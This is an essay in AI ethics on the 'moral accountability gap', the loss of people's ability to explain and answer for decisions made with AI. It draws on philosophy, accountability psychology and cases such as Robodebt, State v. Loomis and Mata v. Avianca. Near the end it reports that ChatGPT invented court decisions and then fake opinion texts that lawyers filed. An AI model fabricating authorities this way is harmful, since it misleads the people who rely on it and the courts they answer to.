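# The moral accountability gap: how AI can leave people unable to explain and answer for decisions

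## What is moral accountability, and what is a gap in it?

A doctor who uses an AI program to read scans may be unable to tell a patient why the program flagged his scan. She can show him the image and report the program's result, but she does not know what in the image led to it, so she cannot fully explain a diagnosis she gives in her own name. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) use a hypothetical case like this in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* to illustrate what they call the moral accountability gap.

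These two philosophers define moral accountability as the expectation that a person will answer at least some of the why-questions that other people ask. Most such questions are ordinary, such as why you were late or why you turned down a job. The friend or relative who asks is often not assigning blame, but trying to understand the other person better. A gap opens when AI makes people less able to "understand, explain, and reflect upon" their own behaviour and that of others. Reflection is part of the definition because a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient will also find it hard to examine that diagnosis herself.

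### From one gap to four

The idea grew out of an argument about blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias asked whom society can justly hold responsible when a machine that learns does harm. With ordinary machines, people usually hold the operator responsible as long as the machine works as the manufacturer specified, because the manual tells her what to expect and so gives her control. If the machine departs from the specification, they hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias argued that this practice fails for learning machines. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted this result. Society must then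 either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which it cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

On the first page of his paper, Matthias lists two things people may mean when they call someone responsible. They may mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly resent, thank, censure or praise her. But the rest of his argument is mainly about control and foresight, which are conditions for fair blame, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read his gap as only one of four.

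They call it the culpability gap. Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or controlled. The gap appears when something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. Their example is an avoidable crash of a partly automated car. The car's behavior depended partly on the driver, the manufacturer, the software suppliers, the other motorists whose data fed the system, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. No single one of them could have predicted or prevented the crash. Large bureaucracies and companies created the same difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, long before AI.

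A moral accountability gap can exist without an accident. If a doctor cannot tell a patient what an AI's diagnosis is based on, there is a gap even if the diagnosis is correct and the patient has no complaint.

Public accountability is the duty of officials and public bodies to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them and pass judgement. A gap in it opens when software makes decisions that caseworkers used to make, and control over those decisions passes to programmers and data analysts whom the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their example from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who built welfare systems for some US states and could not, or would not, say why those systems had made mistakes.

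Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote goals and values that a society shares, which includes preventing harm. People who build or use AI may not recognise that duty, or may lack the skill or the will to act on it. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their ill effects is not her job.

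Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects to grouping the four gaps under one term, because they have different causes and may need different remedies, and treating them together risks confusion. An explanation of how a decision came about, for instance, may do nothing for an injured person who wants redress. He keeps the term for a mismatch in which a harm seems to call for more responsibility than the leading theories can assign to anybody. His objection to the shared label does not rule out a moral accountability gap, and he allows that a missing explainer can be a mismatch too. The objection is also a good reason to keep questions about explanation separate from questions about blame, which the field's vocabulary makes harder than it should be. For example, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use "accountability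 gap" for roughly what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the culpability gap.

### Three kinds of reply

People reply to "why?" in more than one way, and some of the replies are not answers in the sense that matters here.

The simplest kind of explanation names a cause. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, imagines someone in the middle of a sneezing fit who explains that sneezing evolved to ward off pathogens. The explanation is sound and mentions a benefit, but the person did not sneeze in order to get that benefit. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, gives the plainer example of asking someone, "Why are you so short?" This can at most be a request for a cause, because it makes no sense to ask people to justify their height.

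A justifying reason is a consideration that counted in favour of what the person did. Hubbs contrasts the sneezer with a diner who refuses bacon because of an allergy, or because he is Muslim. The diner saw some good in refusing, and this guided him. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener treats such reasons as central to answering. A person who answers explains her motive and the good she saw in her conduct. She does not answer if she only reports what happened, as a detached eyewitness would, or points to the processes in her brain that led to the act.

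Sometimes a person also need only acknowledge his part in what happened, or apologise, rather than give a technical account. Kiener's theory of strict moral answerability extends the duty to answer to some harms that were nobody's fault. He thinks "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough when the facts are already clear.

Suppose the doctor orders a biopsy after the program flags the scan. She can name a cause by saying that the program's score for cancer passed its alarm threshold. If she can add that the nodule has ragged edges and has grown since last year, she has given a justifying reason, which the patient can weigh and a colleague can dispute. If the biopsy proves needless, she can admit that she relied on the program and apologise. When she does not know what the program responded to, she can still report the score or apologise for a mistake, but she may be unable to give a justifying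 reason. She can also point to the program's good record, which is a reason to rely on it in general but does not explain what was suspicious about this patient's scan.

### Owing an answer and being able to give one

Philosophers call a person answerable when others may properly ask her for the reasons that justify her conduct. Smith describes answerability as being open, in principle, to demands for justification. On Smith's account, the person need not have reflected on her reasons at the time or remember them now. It is enough that she had reasons and that others can reasonably expect her to defend them.

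Owing an answer is different from being able to give one. Gardner (2011), in *Relations of Responsibility*, pointed out that a person can owe the use of an ability but not the ability itself, and that this includes the ability to account for oneself, which he called basic responsibility. Similarly, someone with an empty bank account still owes the money she borrowed. Gardner did think, however, that a being without basic responsibility could not owe anyone an account, which is why nobody demands one from a dog. The doctor has this general ability to explain herself, but she lacks the information she needs for one particular explanation.

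Philosophers disagree about whether people are still answerable for an attitude or act they cannot justify. David Shoemaker, whom Hubbs and Smith both set out to rebut, argues that demanding a justification is pointless if the other person has none to offer, and that she is then not answerable for the attitude. One of his cases is the mother of a serial killer who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. Hubbs replies that people ask why for more than one purpose. Sometimes the asker wants information, which a person without reasons cannot give. But the asker may also be calling on someone to defend what he did or stop claiming that it was legitimate. Hubbs uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a petty thief who says that he just felt like it. The thief is answerable even though he has no justification. He accepts that the question was fair, and he can still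 admit that the theft was wrong.

Hubbs seems to have the stronger argument, but the doctor is probably answerable for her decision even by Shoemaker's test. Shoemaker's examples concern feelings that, in his view, are not based on reasons at all. The doctor made her decision because she judged the program worth relying on.

So the gap lies in the ability, which fits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's wording. They define moral accountability as an expectation (in one place, as a duty) and the gap as a loss of capacity. The patient may expect an explanation just as she did before the hospital bought the program, but the doctor is less able to give one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people who cannot make sense of a system may also become less willing to discuss their own part in it, and that their employers may give them no incentive or occasion to do so. A hospital can therefore name a doctor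 to answer for every scan, which settles who has the status, without making that doctor any better able to explain any of them.

### Why a trained model's numbers do not read as reasons

Older diagnostic programs, called expert systems, followed written rules. A system for finding faults in a motor might contain the rule that if the engine turns over but does not start, the fuel supply is suspect, and anyone could read the rule and correct it. A deep learning model has layers of simple connected units instead of written rules. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable "weights", adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to the next layer. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 and weights of 0.5 and −1.2, for example, the total is 0.40 − 0.36, or 0.04. When the model reads a scan, the first numbers are the brightness of the pixels and the last is a score for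 cancer. Before training, the scores are useless. Developers then run the model on many scans whose diagnosis they already know, measure how far each score is from the right answer, and calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error. They repeat this many times, until the model also scores well on scans that were not used in training. Nobody has to write down what a tumour looks like. Matthias observed that such networks can learn distinctions for which the human trainer cannot supply a rule.

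A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its path from input to output, so the same program may be more opaque to a doctor than to an engineer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that the way a deep learning model separates a positive from a negative diagnosis is to an important extent inaccessible even to its designers. They can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication, but there may be many millions of weights. Most of them affect the diagnosis on every scan, and there is usually no single one that represents a ragged edge or growth since last year. Researchers can now pick out some of the internal patterns that correspond to recognisable features, so Matthias's 2004 claim that people could learn what a network had stored only by testing how it behaved is now too strong. These partial findings still rarely amount to a full account of one diagnosis. Even the complete arithmetic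 would only describe in detail what caused the diagnosis, and the doctor would still have to find out whether anything in it was a reason to do a biopsy.

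## Why does it matter that people can answer for what they do?

Some philosophers think something is missing when a doctor cannot explain a program's diagnosis, even if the program is right about the scan and the treatment works. They disagree about what is missing. Some hold that giving reasons for what one does is part of living as a thinking person, so the doctor herself is worse off. Others hold that she owes the patient her reasons. Many people also expect the practice of asking for and giving reasons to have good effects, such as more careful work, and psychologists have tested some of these effects.

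### Giving an account of oneself

One reason people like to have excuses ready is that an excuse can spare them unpleasant consequences. A driver who can excuse a crash, for example, may escape a fine. Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, calls this the Hobbesian story, because it assumes that rational people mainly want to avoid such consequences. He thinks it is true, but that another story, which he traces to Aristotle, goes deeper. People can act for reasons, and anyone who can do that cannot help wanting to do it well. Someone who asks why she should want this is already asking for a reason, so she already has the aim. People therefore want there to have been good reasons for what they did, even if nobody would punish them.

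Gardner's favourite illustration is a series of English criminal cases from the early 1990s, in which women had killed the men who abused them. Either of two defences could reduce a murder verdict to manslaughter. For diminished responsibility, a woman needed psychiatric evidence that years of abuse had left her with a disorder such as "learned helplessness". For provocation, she had to show that it was reasonable to become as angry as she did, and judges had added restrictions that made this plea hard to win. Campaigners pressed for provocation anyway. Gardner explains this by pointing out that a woman who pleads provocation still gives reasons for what she did, even though she admits that they did not justify the killing, while a woman who pleads diminished responsibility offers only a cause. He argues that a wish to protect the women's reputations is not enough to explain the campaign,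 because it leaves open why one verdict should be better for a reputation than the other.

The women wanted to keep their basic responsibility, which in Gardner's view people exercise by offering justifications and excuses. Someone who offers a justification claims that her reasons for acting were good enough, while someone who offers an excuse admits that they were not but claims that the fear, anger or belief behind the act was reasonable. In one of Gardner's examples, a person strays onto the set of an action film, thinks the fighting is real and injures someone in what he believes is self-defence.

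A person with this ability can act on a reason and later give that same reason, without inventing a better one. Suppose an engineer works out a month later that the program had responded to the ragged edges of the nodule. The doctor can now tell the patient what the program picked up, but if she had not noticed the edges herself, her reason for ordering the biopsy was still that the program had flagged the scan.

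Gardner's argument supports the value of being able to explain what we do in general, more than the value of explaining every act. The doctor still has that general ability when she cannot explain one scan. Likewise, a driver gives up very little by letting a navigation app choose the route. The loss becomes serious when the decisions a person cannot explain make up much of her work, or are the ones she most wants to be able to defend.

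Gardner also denies that people owe their accounts to anyone in particular. If the doctor's account of herself is good, it is equally good for a judge, her friends in the pub or a stranger on the bus. He values criminal trials partly because the defendant explains herself in public, and he would hesitate to abolish them even if the state stopped punishing anyone. Figueroa Rubio (2024), in *No Making Responsible, We Might Say, Without Holding Responsible*, doubts that the audience matters so little. In his view, people give accounts of themselves for others and together with others, and the relationship helps determine which reasons are relevant.

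Michael McKenna's *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* (2019) compares holding someone responsible to a conversation. In his example, two friends, Leslie and Daphne, meet for coffee, and Leslie makes a remark about Hispanics that Daphne takes to be racist. McKenna calls this the moral contribution, because actions, like remarks, can show how much regard people have for others. Daphne then goes to lunch with a Hispanic friend of theirs and does not invite Leslie. This is the moral address, and Leslie can understand it only because the three usually eat together. Leslie's reply, which may be an apology, an excuse or a refusal to back down, is the moral account.

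McKenna thinks such an exchange can be good apart from its results. Daphne shows that she cares about morality, and Leslie can feel the loss of the lunch only because she cares about belonging. Their exchange aims to keep a moral community together, and it has some worth even if the friendship ends. Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who doubts that anyone deserves blame, objects that the pain of blame is at best a means to something good, like the pain of a vaccination. McKenna compares it instead to grief, which hurts, though a person who did not mourn her mother would have a poorer life. He does not think we can separate the pain from the love and call only the love good.

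Defenders of moral accountability need not worry about the dispute over pain, since everyday why-questions are not meant to hurt. For the same reason, McKenna's theory of blame can be applied to these questions only with some care, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite him in support of something wider than blame. One idea still seems to apply: people can learn something from how others act, and may reply to it. A patient can usually learn from his doctor's decision how she weighed his fear of surgery against the risk of waiting. If she simply passed on the program's result, he can learn little about that from the decision, and her answer to his question cannot make up for it.

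### Reasons for the people affected

Writers on AI often argue that operators need explanations so that they know what they are doing. This idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for an act only if they control it and are not ignorant of it. He counted ignorance of the instrument as one kind of ignorance. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) applies this to a judge who relies on a program's estimate that a defendant will offend again. If she does not know how the program arrived at its estimate, then in a sense she does not know what she is doing when she passes sentence.

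Coeckelbergh's contribution is to consider the same case from the defendant's side. The sentence changes the defendant's life, so he can rightly ask why he received it. A judge who cannot tell him has failed him as well as falling short as a judge. Coeckelbergh argues that respect for people as autonomous and social beings requires those who use or build AI to give reasons to the people it affects. Others may ask on behalf of someone who cannot. He explicitly assumes that an AI system cannot be a responsible agent, so a human being must give the reasons.

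Coeckelbergh's argument also limits how much anyone has to explain. People do not expect a complete chain of causes from each other. When they explain something, they pick out what the other person wants and needs to know, and he thinks it would be unfair to ask more of people who work with AI. The system only has to be transparent enough for a human to give that kind of explanation. The human must also be able to imagine what the affected person might ask, and developers can help by asking such people in advance what they would want to know. High-frequency trading and some military systems make so many decisions so quickly that any request for an explanation comes too late. Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow that much automation.

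Coeckelbergh and Gardner would judge some cases differently. Suppose the doctor gives her colleagues a full and honest account of a scan but never speaks to the patient. On Gardner's view she has shown that she can answer for what she does, but on Coeckelbergh's she still owes the patient an explanation. Coeckelbergh's view seems closer to what most patients would say.

However, Coeckelbergh's principle is too broad as it stands. A baker loses money when his customers move to a new shop across the street, and he may badly want to know why they left, but they do not owe him an explanation. The obligation to explain must therefore depend on something besides the effect on him. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) offers a plausible source for it by focusing on people who, unlike the baker and his customers, already have duties of care towards each other, such as doctors and patients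 or judges and defendants.

Susienka also asks for more than an explanation. She argues that someone sentenced to life in prison, or refused a life-saving treatment by an insurer, deserves to have a human make the decision, understand what it means for their particular life, and tell them. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and thinks it would matter even if human experts agreed with every decision the AI made. Even a perfect explanation from a machine would therefore not answer her objection, though it might satisfy someone who only wanted to know the reasons.

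### Does having to answer make people more careful?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also claim that moral accountability has practical benefits. When people exchange questions and reasons, they learn why things happened and come to trust each other more. People who know they may have to explain themselves also become more aware of how they affect others, and so behave better. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not test these claims. Psychologists have studied the last one for decades, usually by telling some participants in an experiment that they will have to justify their judgements afterwards.

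The effects of accountability depend heavily on who will ask for an explanation and when people learn that they will have to give one. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that people were most likely to think hard and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would be accountable to an audience whose views they did not know. They also had to expect that audience to be reasonably well informed, to care about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement, and to have a legitimate reason to ask.

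The conditions make sense if people prefer to save effort. Someone who knows what her boss thinks can agree with him, and someone who has already committed herself to a view can spend her energy defending it. Someone who can do neither has to work out what objections a critic might raise, and doing so improves her thinking. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US officials, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

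Other forms of accountability can do harm. Hall (2015) reviews research on accountability at work and lists studies that linked it to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) write in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that accountability may change how intelligence analysts think or only what they say they think, depending on the audience.

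In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affects people's use of an automated aid. Students did a simulated flying task in which a computer prompted them when something needed attention. The computer was usually right, and the students had other instruments to check it against. They could miss a problem because the computer had not pointed it out, or follow a wrong instruction even though the instruments contradicted it. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. Accountability for narrower parts of the task, such as speed of response, did not have the same benefit.

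In an earlier simulator study by the same group, however, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

In all these experiments, the researchers varied whether people expected to answer for their decisions but did not change their ability to do so. The students could respond to the pressure by looking at another instrument. A doctor can look at the scan again, and if she reads scans well, expecting to be asked may well make her do so. But when an opaque AI program reports a pattern that no human can see, she has nothing to check. Accountability then gives her a reason to be careful but no way to act on it, and she may protect herself by always following the program, particularly if she thinks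 her hospital would find that easiest to defend. So the research supports a narrower claim than Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make. Having to answer can improve conduct if the right person asks at the right time and the operator has independent evidence to consult.

### Do reasons earn trust or only agreement?

A different problem for the claim about trust is that people often go along with a reason without examining it. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person had only five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a request with no reason, and 94 percent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93 percent also agreed when the person said only that they had to make copies, which explained nothing. With twenty pages, this empty reason made no difference. Only 24 percent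 agreed with or without it, while 42 percent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush.

Explanations from AI systems can have a similar effect even when more is at stake than a short wait. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, and did not lead to better decisions than showing how confident the AI was.

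Neither experiment measured trust between two people who know each other, such as a doctor and her patient, but both show that agreement is poor evidence of trust. A patient who nods when his doctor mentions a score may be agreeing as the people at the photocopier did. An explanation helps him judge whether to trust the diagnosis only if it could also lead him to object, for example by letting him tell her that the "new" shadow on his lung is an old scar. That is a good reason to want real explanations, but it is a weaker claim than saying that explanations build trust. A doctor who honestly explains a weak case may find that her patient trusts the diagnosis less.

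### Would anything be lost without it?

Some philosophers think that people worry too much about responsibility gaps, and one of them, John Danaher, argues that some gaps are welcome. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) reports that in 2016 Danaher feared the public would lose trust in the law if it could find nobody to punish for harm done by a machine. His later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), considers the burden that responsibility places on the person who has it. A choice is tragic when every option wrongs somebody or gives up something important, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two dying patients.

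Danaher describes several ways people cope with tragic choices. They may persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, which is a delusion. They may make the choice and live with the guilt, which can damage them. Or they may pass the choice to someone else, who then has the same burden. A machine feels no guilt, so people could get relief by handing it the choice, without burdening anyone else. But they get that relief only if they accept that afterwards nobody is responsible in the full sense.

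This is a humane argument, and accounts of doctors in overwhelmed hospitals show its appeal. Susienka would reply that the family of the patient who did not get the ventilator should hear about it from someone who understands what they have lost. She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions lose some of their own capacity to make them. Both points are persuasive, though the second is partly a prediction about skills. A hospital could give Danaher much of what he wants by adopting a rule for allocating ventilators, letting a program apply it, and having a named committee explain it to families. The doctor at the bedside would be spared the choice, and someone could still answer for it. This works only if the committee can say what the rule is, so it does not justify using an opaque system. In any case, few of the decisions people now make with AI are tragic in Danaher's sense.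 The doctor with the scan, for example, has a question with a right answer, and she needs help finding it more than relief from guilt.

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, puts the burden of proof on those who worry about such gaps, asking them to say more clearly when gaps occur and why they matter. He considers two main concerns, that gaps have bad consequences and that they make it impossible to fight wars justly, and finds neither convincing. On the demand for punishment, for example, he points out that the law can impose sanctions to influence future behaviour without first establishing that anyone deserves to suffer.

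That is a good answer to worries about culpability, but it does not address the patient who wants to know why he needs a biopsy, since he is not looking for anyone to punish. It is still fair to ask Königs's question about his case, and Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, offers a useful test. He argues that people should fill a gap only if six conditions are met, including that the situation threatens more than trivial harm, that filling the gap would serve a good connected with responsibility, and that no other means would achieve that good. The practical benefits of moral accountability have trouble meeting the last condition, because a hospital that wants fewer mistakes can test the program more thoroughly or have a second doctor read each scan. The patient's claim meets it more easily, because if he is owed the reasons of the doctor treating him, nobody else's reasons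 will do.

Dane Leigh Gogoshin goes further than Königs and asks whether responsibility as people now practise it is worth protecting. She argues that its two main purposes are to encourage good behaviour and to repair harm, and that praise and blame serve both badly. People who fear blame learn to avoid it, but do not necessarily learn to care about others. Wrongdoers from poor or troubled backgrounds often cannot make the amends that others demand, and then receive more blame for failing. In her view, the things worth protecting, such as trust and cooperation, do not depend on anyone deserving blame, so machines that cannot deserve it do not threaten them.

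She takes her main examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota's early car factories punished workers for mistakes, so the workers hid them, and small faults grew into large ones. Toyota later treated each reported fault as useful information about the whole process, and the quality of its cars rose. Air traffic control adopted a similar approach, and its error rate fell sharply. These accounts are brief and second-hand, and other changes may have contributed to the improvements, but they fit what Lerner and Tetlock found about audiences.

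Toyota's experience also supports the case for moral accountability. Once the company stopped threatening its workers, they could say what they had done and why a part had gone wrong, and the company needed them to say it. Forgiving faults would have achieved nothing if nobody could explain them. Gogoshin accepts that people care about getting answers, and gives a doctor's diagnosis as an example. She also notes that the sceptics' arguments against deserved blame don't rule out responsibility in the sense of answerability. Her own objection is to culpability, and someone could accept it completely and still want the doctor to be able to explain the diagnosis.

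The disagreement is about how much explanation is enough. Gogoshin would let the people with a stake in an AI system decide beforehand whether to accept it, based on what it does, how often it fails and whether it serves the public. Someone must be able to tell them these things, so some people would still have to answer for the system as a whole. But a patient who accepted the system on those terms would have no assurance that anyone could tell him why it flagged his scan.

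## How does AI weaken the ability to answer?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe four ways operators can lose the ability to explain and answer for a decision. The decision may pass through so many people and systems that nobody knows their own part in it. The system may contain a learned model that nobody can follow. A company may keep the workings secret. Or the workplace may give people no occasion or incentive to explain themselves. A person can also hand over the reasoning itself and so never have any reasons to give, a fifth way that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not list.

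These often occur together, but separating them helps because the missing answer is in a different place each time, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

### A chain too long to see

A benefits caseworker used to handle a claim from start to finish. She met the claimant, read his payslips, applied the rules with some discretion and wrote the decision. If he asked why his payment had fallen, she could usually tell him, because she had calculated it herself. In many agencies, software now does that work, using records from elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that public bodies exchange far more data than they used to, and that each may add something to a record before passing it on.

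Suppose the payment falls because the system shows that the claimant earned too much in March. The caseworker can read him the figure and, with some effort, may find that it came from the tax office. But the tax office holds annual incomes, and somebody decided to convert them to fortnightly ones by dividing by 26. A man who earned $26,000 between July and December and nothing for the rest of the tax year then appears to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when he was out of work and rightly claimed benefits. Australia's government raised hundreds of thousands of welfare debts by averaging incomes this way under the Robodebt scheme, which a royal commission condemned in 2023.

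When several people each handle one step of a decision, it can happen that none of them can explain the whole. The tax official knows that the figures are annual, the programmer knows that the specification said to divide them by 26, and someone in the ministry knows why that seemed cheaper than asking employers for payslips. Each could truthfully explain one step, but none could tell the claimant why he owes money. The caseworker, who has to face him, may know least of all and may not even be sure of her own role. If the software has already fixed the amount, she could be deciding the claim, checking it or only delivering the news, and until she knows which, she cannot say what she is answering for.

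Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, named the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about the moral responsibility of public officials, and most later writers have also applied the phrase to blame. Explanations are scattered among many people in the same way, but putting one back together is easier than dividing blame fairly. The pieces still exist in people's memories and files, and an inquiry that can summon everyone involved can often assemble them, as the royal commission largely did. The caseworker has neither the time nor the authority to do that for one claimant.

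### A model nobody can follow

When a learned model produces the decision, summoning everyone involved may not help explain it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity, mainly in the context of armed forces. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could follow its workings but there are too many connections to get through, or if its developers retrain it every few weeks, so that each review is soon out of date. It is opaque in principle if no human could follow it at all, which might be because nobody yet understands the mathematics, because people cannot tell what the model's layers have to do with the task, or because the system rewrites its own program while it runs.

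Wood and Rebera think virtually every model trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways. Calling this opacity "in principle" seems too strong, since the first two obstacles are things people do not know yet, and a log could record a program's changes to itself. But a commander who has to explain a strike this week cannot use methods that do not exist yet.

In one example, security services use a system that identifies objects in video, and it flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator checks the footage, sees no weapon and takes no action. She cannot say why the system flagged him, but this hardly matters, because she can give her own reason for leaving him alone.

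A commander with worse footage has more difficulty explaining a strike. Suppose he sees a man carrying something long, wrapped in cloth, and the system gives the man a high threat score. He orders a strike, and a military lawyer later asks why he chose this man. The commander can describe the system's test results and the rules that allowed him to act on a high score, but he cannot say what made the man look like a fighter. The manufacturer's engineers and the people who labelled the training images cannot say either.

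Opacity also limits the precautions he can take. If he knew that the system mistook camera tripods for rifles, he could keep it away from places where journalists work. Wood and Rebera point out that users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes it can make, and so may be unable to set sensible limits on its use. The danger grows if the same system controls a weapon that can fire without approval, because nobody looks at the footage first and no human has a reason for choosing this man rather than another.

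Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can still answer for sending it. That seems right, although the lawyer asked about the man rather than about the decision to send the system.

### A formula its owner keeps secret

The best-known case of secrecy is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that uses a person's criminal record and an interview to estimate how likely he is to offend again. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its measures. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled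 out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the program's maker, Northpointe, treated the way it weighed his answers as a trade secret. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the information that went into the scores, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and said he would have imposed it without the scores. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required future reports to carry warnings, including one about the secrecy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

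A judge in this position can see the program's inputs and output, and someone at Northpointe knows how it calculates one from the other. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent offences as a weighted sum of a few items, such as the person's age, age at first arrest and history of violence. The company derived the weights from data, but there are few enough of them to read, so anyone who had them could quickly tell a defendant how much his age had counted against him.

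The weights alone would not justify a sentence. Young men reoffend more often, which is a reason to think a particular young man is more likely to reoffend, but much less clearly a reason to keep him in prison longer. Disclosing the weights would at least let the judge see that he had to defend basing a longer sentence on that prediction.

Loomis's case is a weaker example of the moral accountability gap than its fame suggests, because the judge could explain most of the sentence without the risk scores. He could not explain whatever they had added. He said they made no difference, which answers that worry but makes it hard to see why he mentioned them.

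Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give two commercial motives for such secrecy: companies fear industrial espionage and want to tie customers to their own support services. Neither motive depends on how difficult the system is to understand.

### Nobody asks

A recruiter uses software to rank 600 applications for one job by points for qualifications and experience. She can look up the scoring rules at any time. She reads the top twenty applications and interviews six people, and the software sends everyone else a standard rejection letter. One rejected applicant ranked 212th because she had spent two years looking after her father, and the rules deduct points for gaps in employment.

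If this applicant had phoned the next morning, the recruiter could have opened her file, found the deduction and either defended the rule or realised that it was a bad one. But the letter gives no phone number. The recruiter's manager judges her by how fast she fills each job, and the software deletes the rankings after a month. When the applicant's lawyer writes in the spring, the recruiter has no record to look up and does not remember the applicant's name.

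On the first morning, the recruiter could explain her decisions but had no need to. By the spring she no longer can, because explaining one decision out of 600 takes notes or memories, and people keep those for decisions they expect to discuss. If Lerner and Tetlock are right, she may also have thought less about the rule at the time.

The recruiter also loses a chance to reflect. Nobody asks her a question that would make her wonder whether caring for a parent should count against someone, so she applies the rule hundreds of times without noticing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write of missing "institutional spaces", meaning settings that encourage such explanations. Examples would be an appeal hearing or a weekly meeting where recruiters review a few rejected files. They think engineers lack such settings too. The law can create some of these settings by giving applicants a right to an explanation.

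### Reasons the person never had

In each of these cases, something prevents the operator from answering, or nobody asks them to. But a person can have full access to the facts, the training to understand them and a judge who is likely to ask, and still be unable to explain the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point about people losing the willingness to explain, but they attribute this to systems that people cannot understand. Lawyers who file citations invented by AI show that people can also be left without an explanation when the system's logic hardly matters.

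The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued an airline, saying a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the airline's lawyers could not find them. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. The lawyer who had done the research told the judge he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. The colleague who signed the brief had not read any of the cases it cited. Castel sanctioned both, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts now quote that line to other lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

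When the judge asked for the basis of their argument, the lawyers at first gave him more output from ChatGPT. They needed to know whether a case existed and what the court had decided, and they could have checked both in a legal database. Unlike a commander who may need to know why a model flagged a man, they did not need to know why ChatGPT had produced a particular sentence. They could not answer the judge because they had skipped the reading that would have given them reasons of their own.

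In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues that people experience an act as their own by linking it to their reasons for doing it, and that someone who leans on an automated system can lose that link. He uses the engineer Mary Cummings's term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance this creates between people and the results of their actions. He is more concerned about this than about opacity. His evidence comes from other people's research, much of it on older kinds of automation, so it makes the effect plausible for chatbots but doesn't show how large it is.

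The lawyers in *Mata* were careless, and the judge knew they were to blame, but they still could not defend what they had filed. That is a good reason to treat the case separately from the car crash that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine, for which nobody deserves the blame. A lack of incentives cannot explain the lawyers' failure, since the other side's lawyers earn their fees partly by finding such mistakes.

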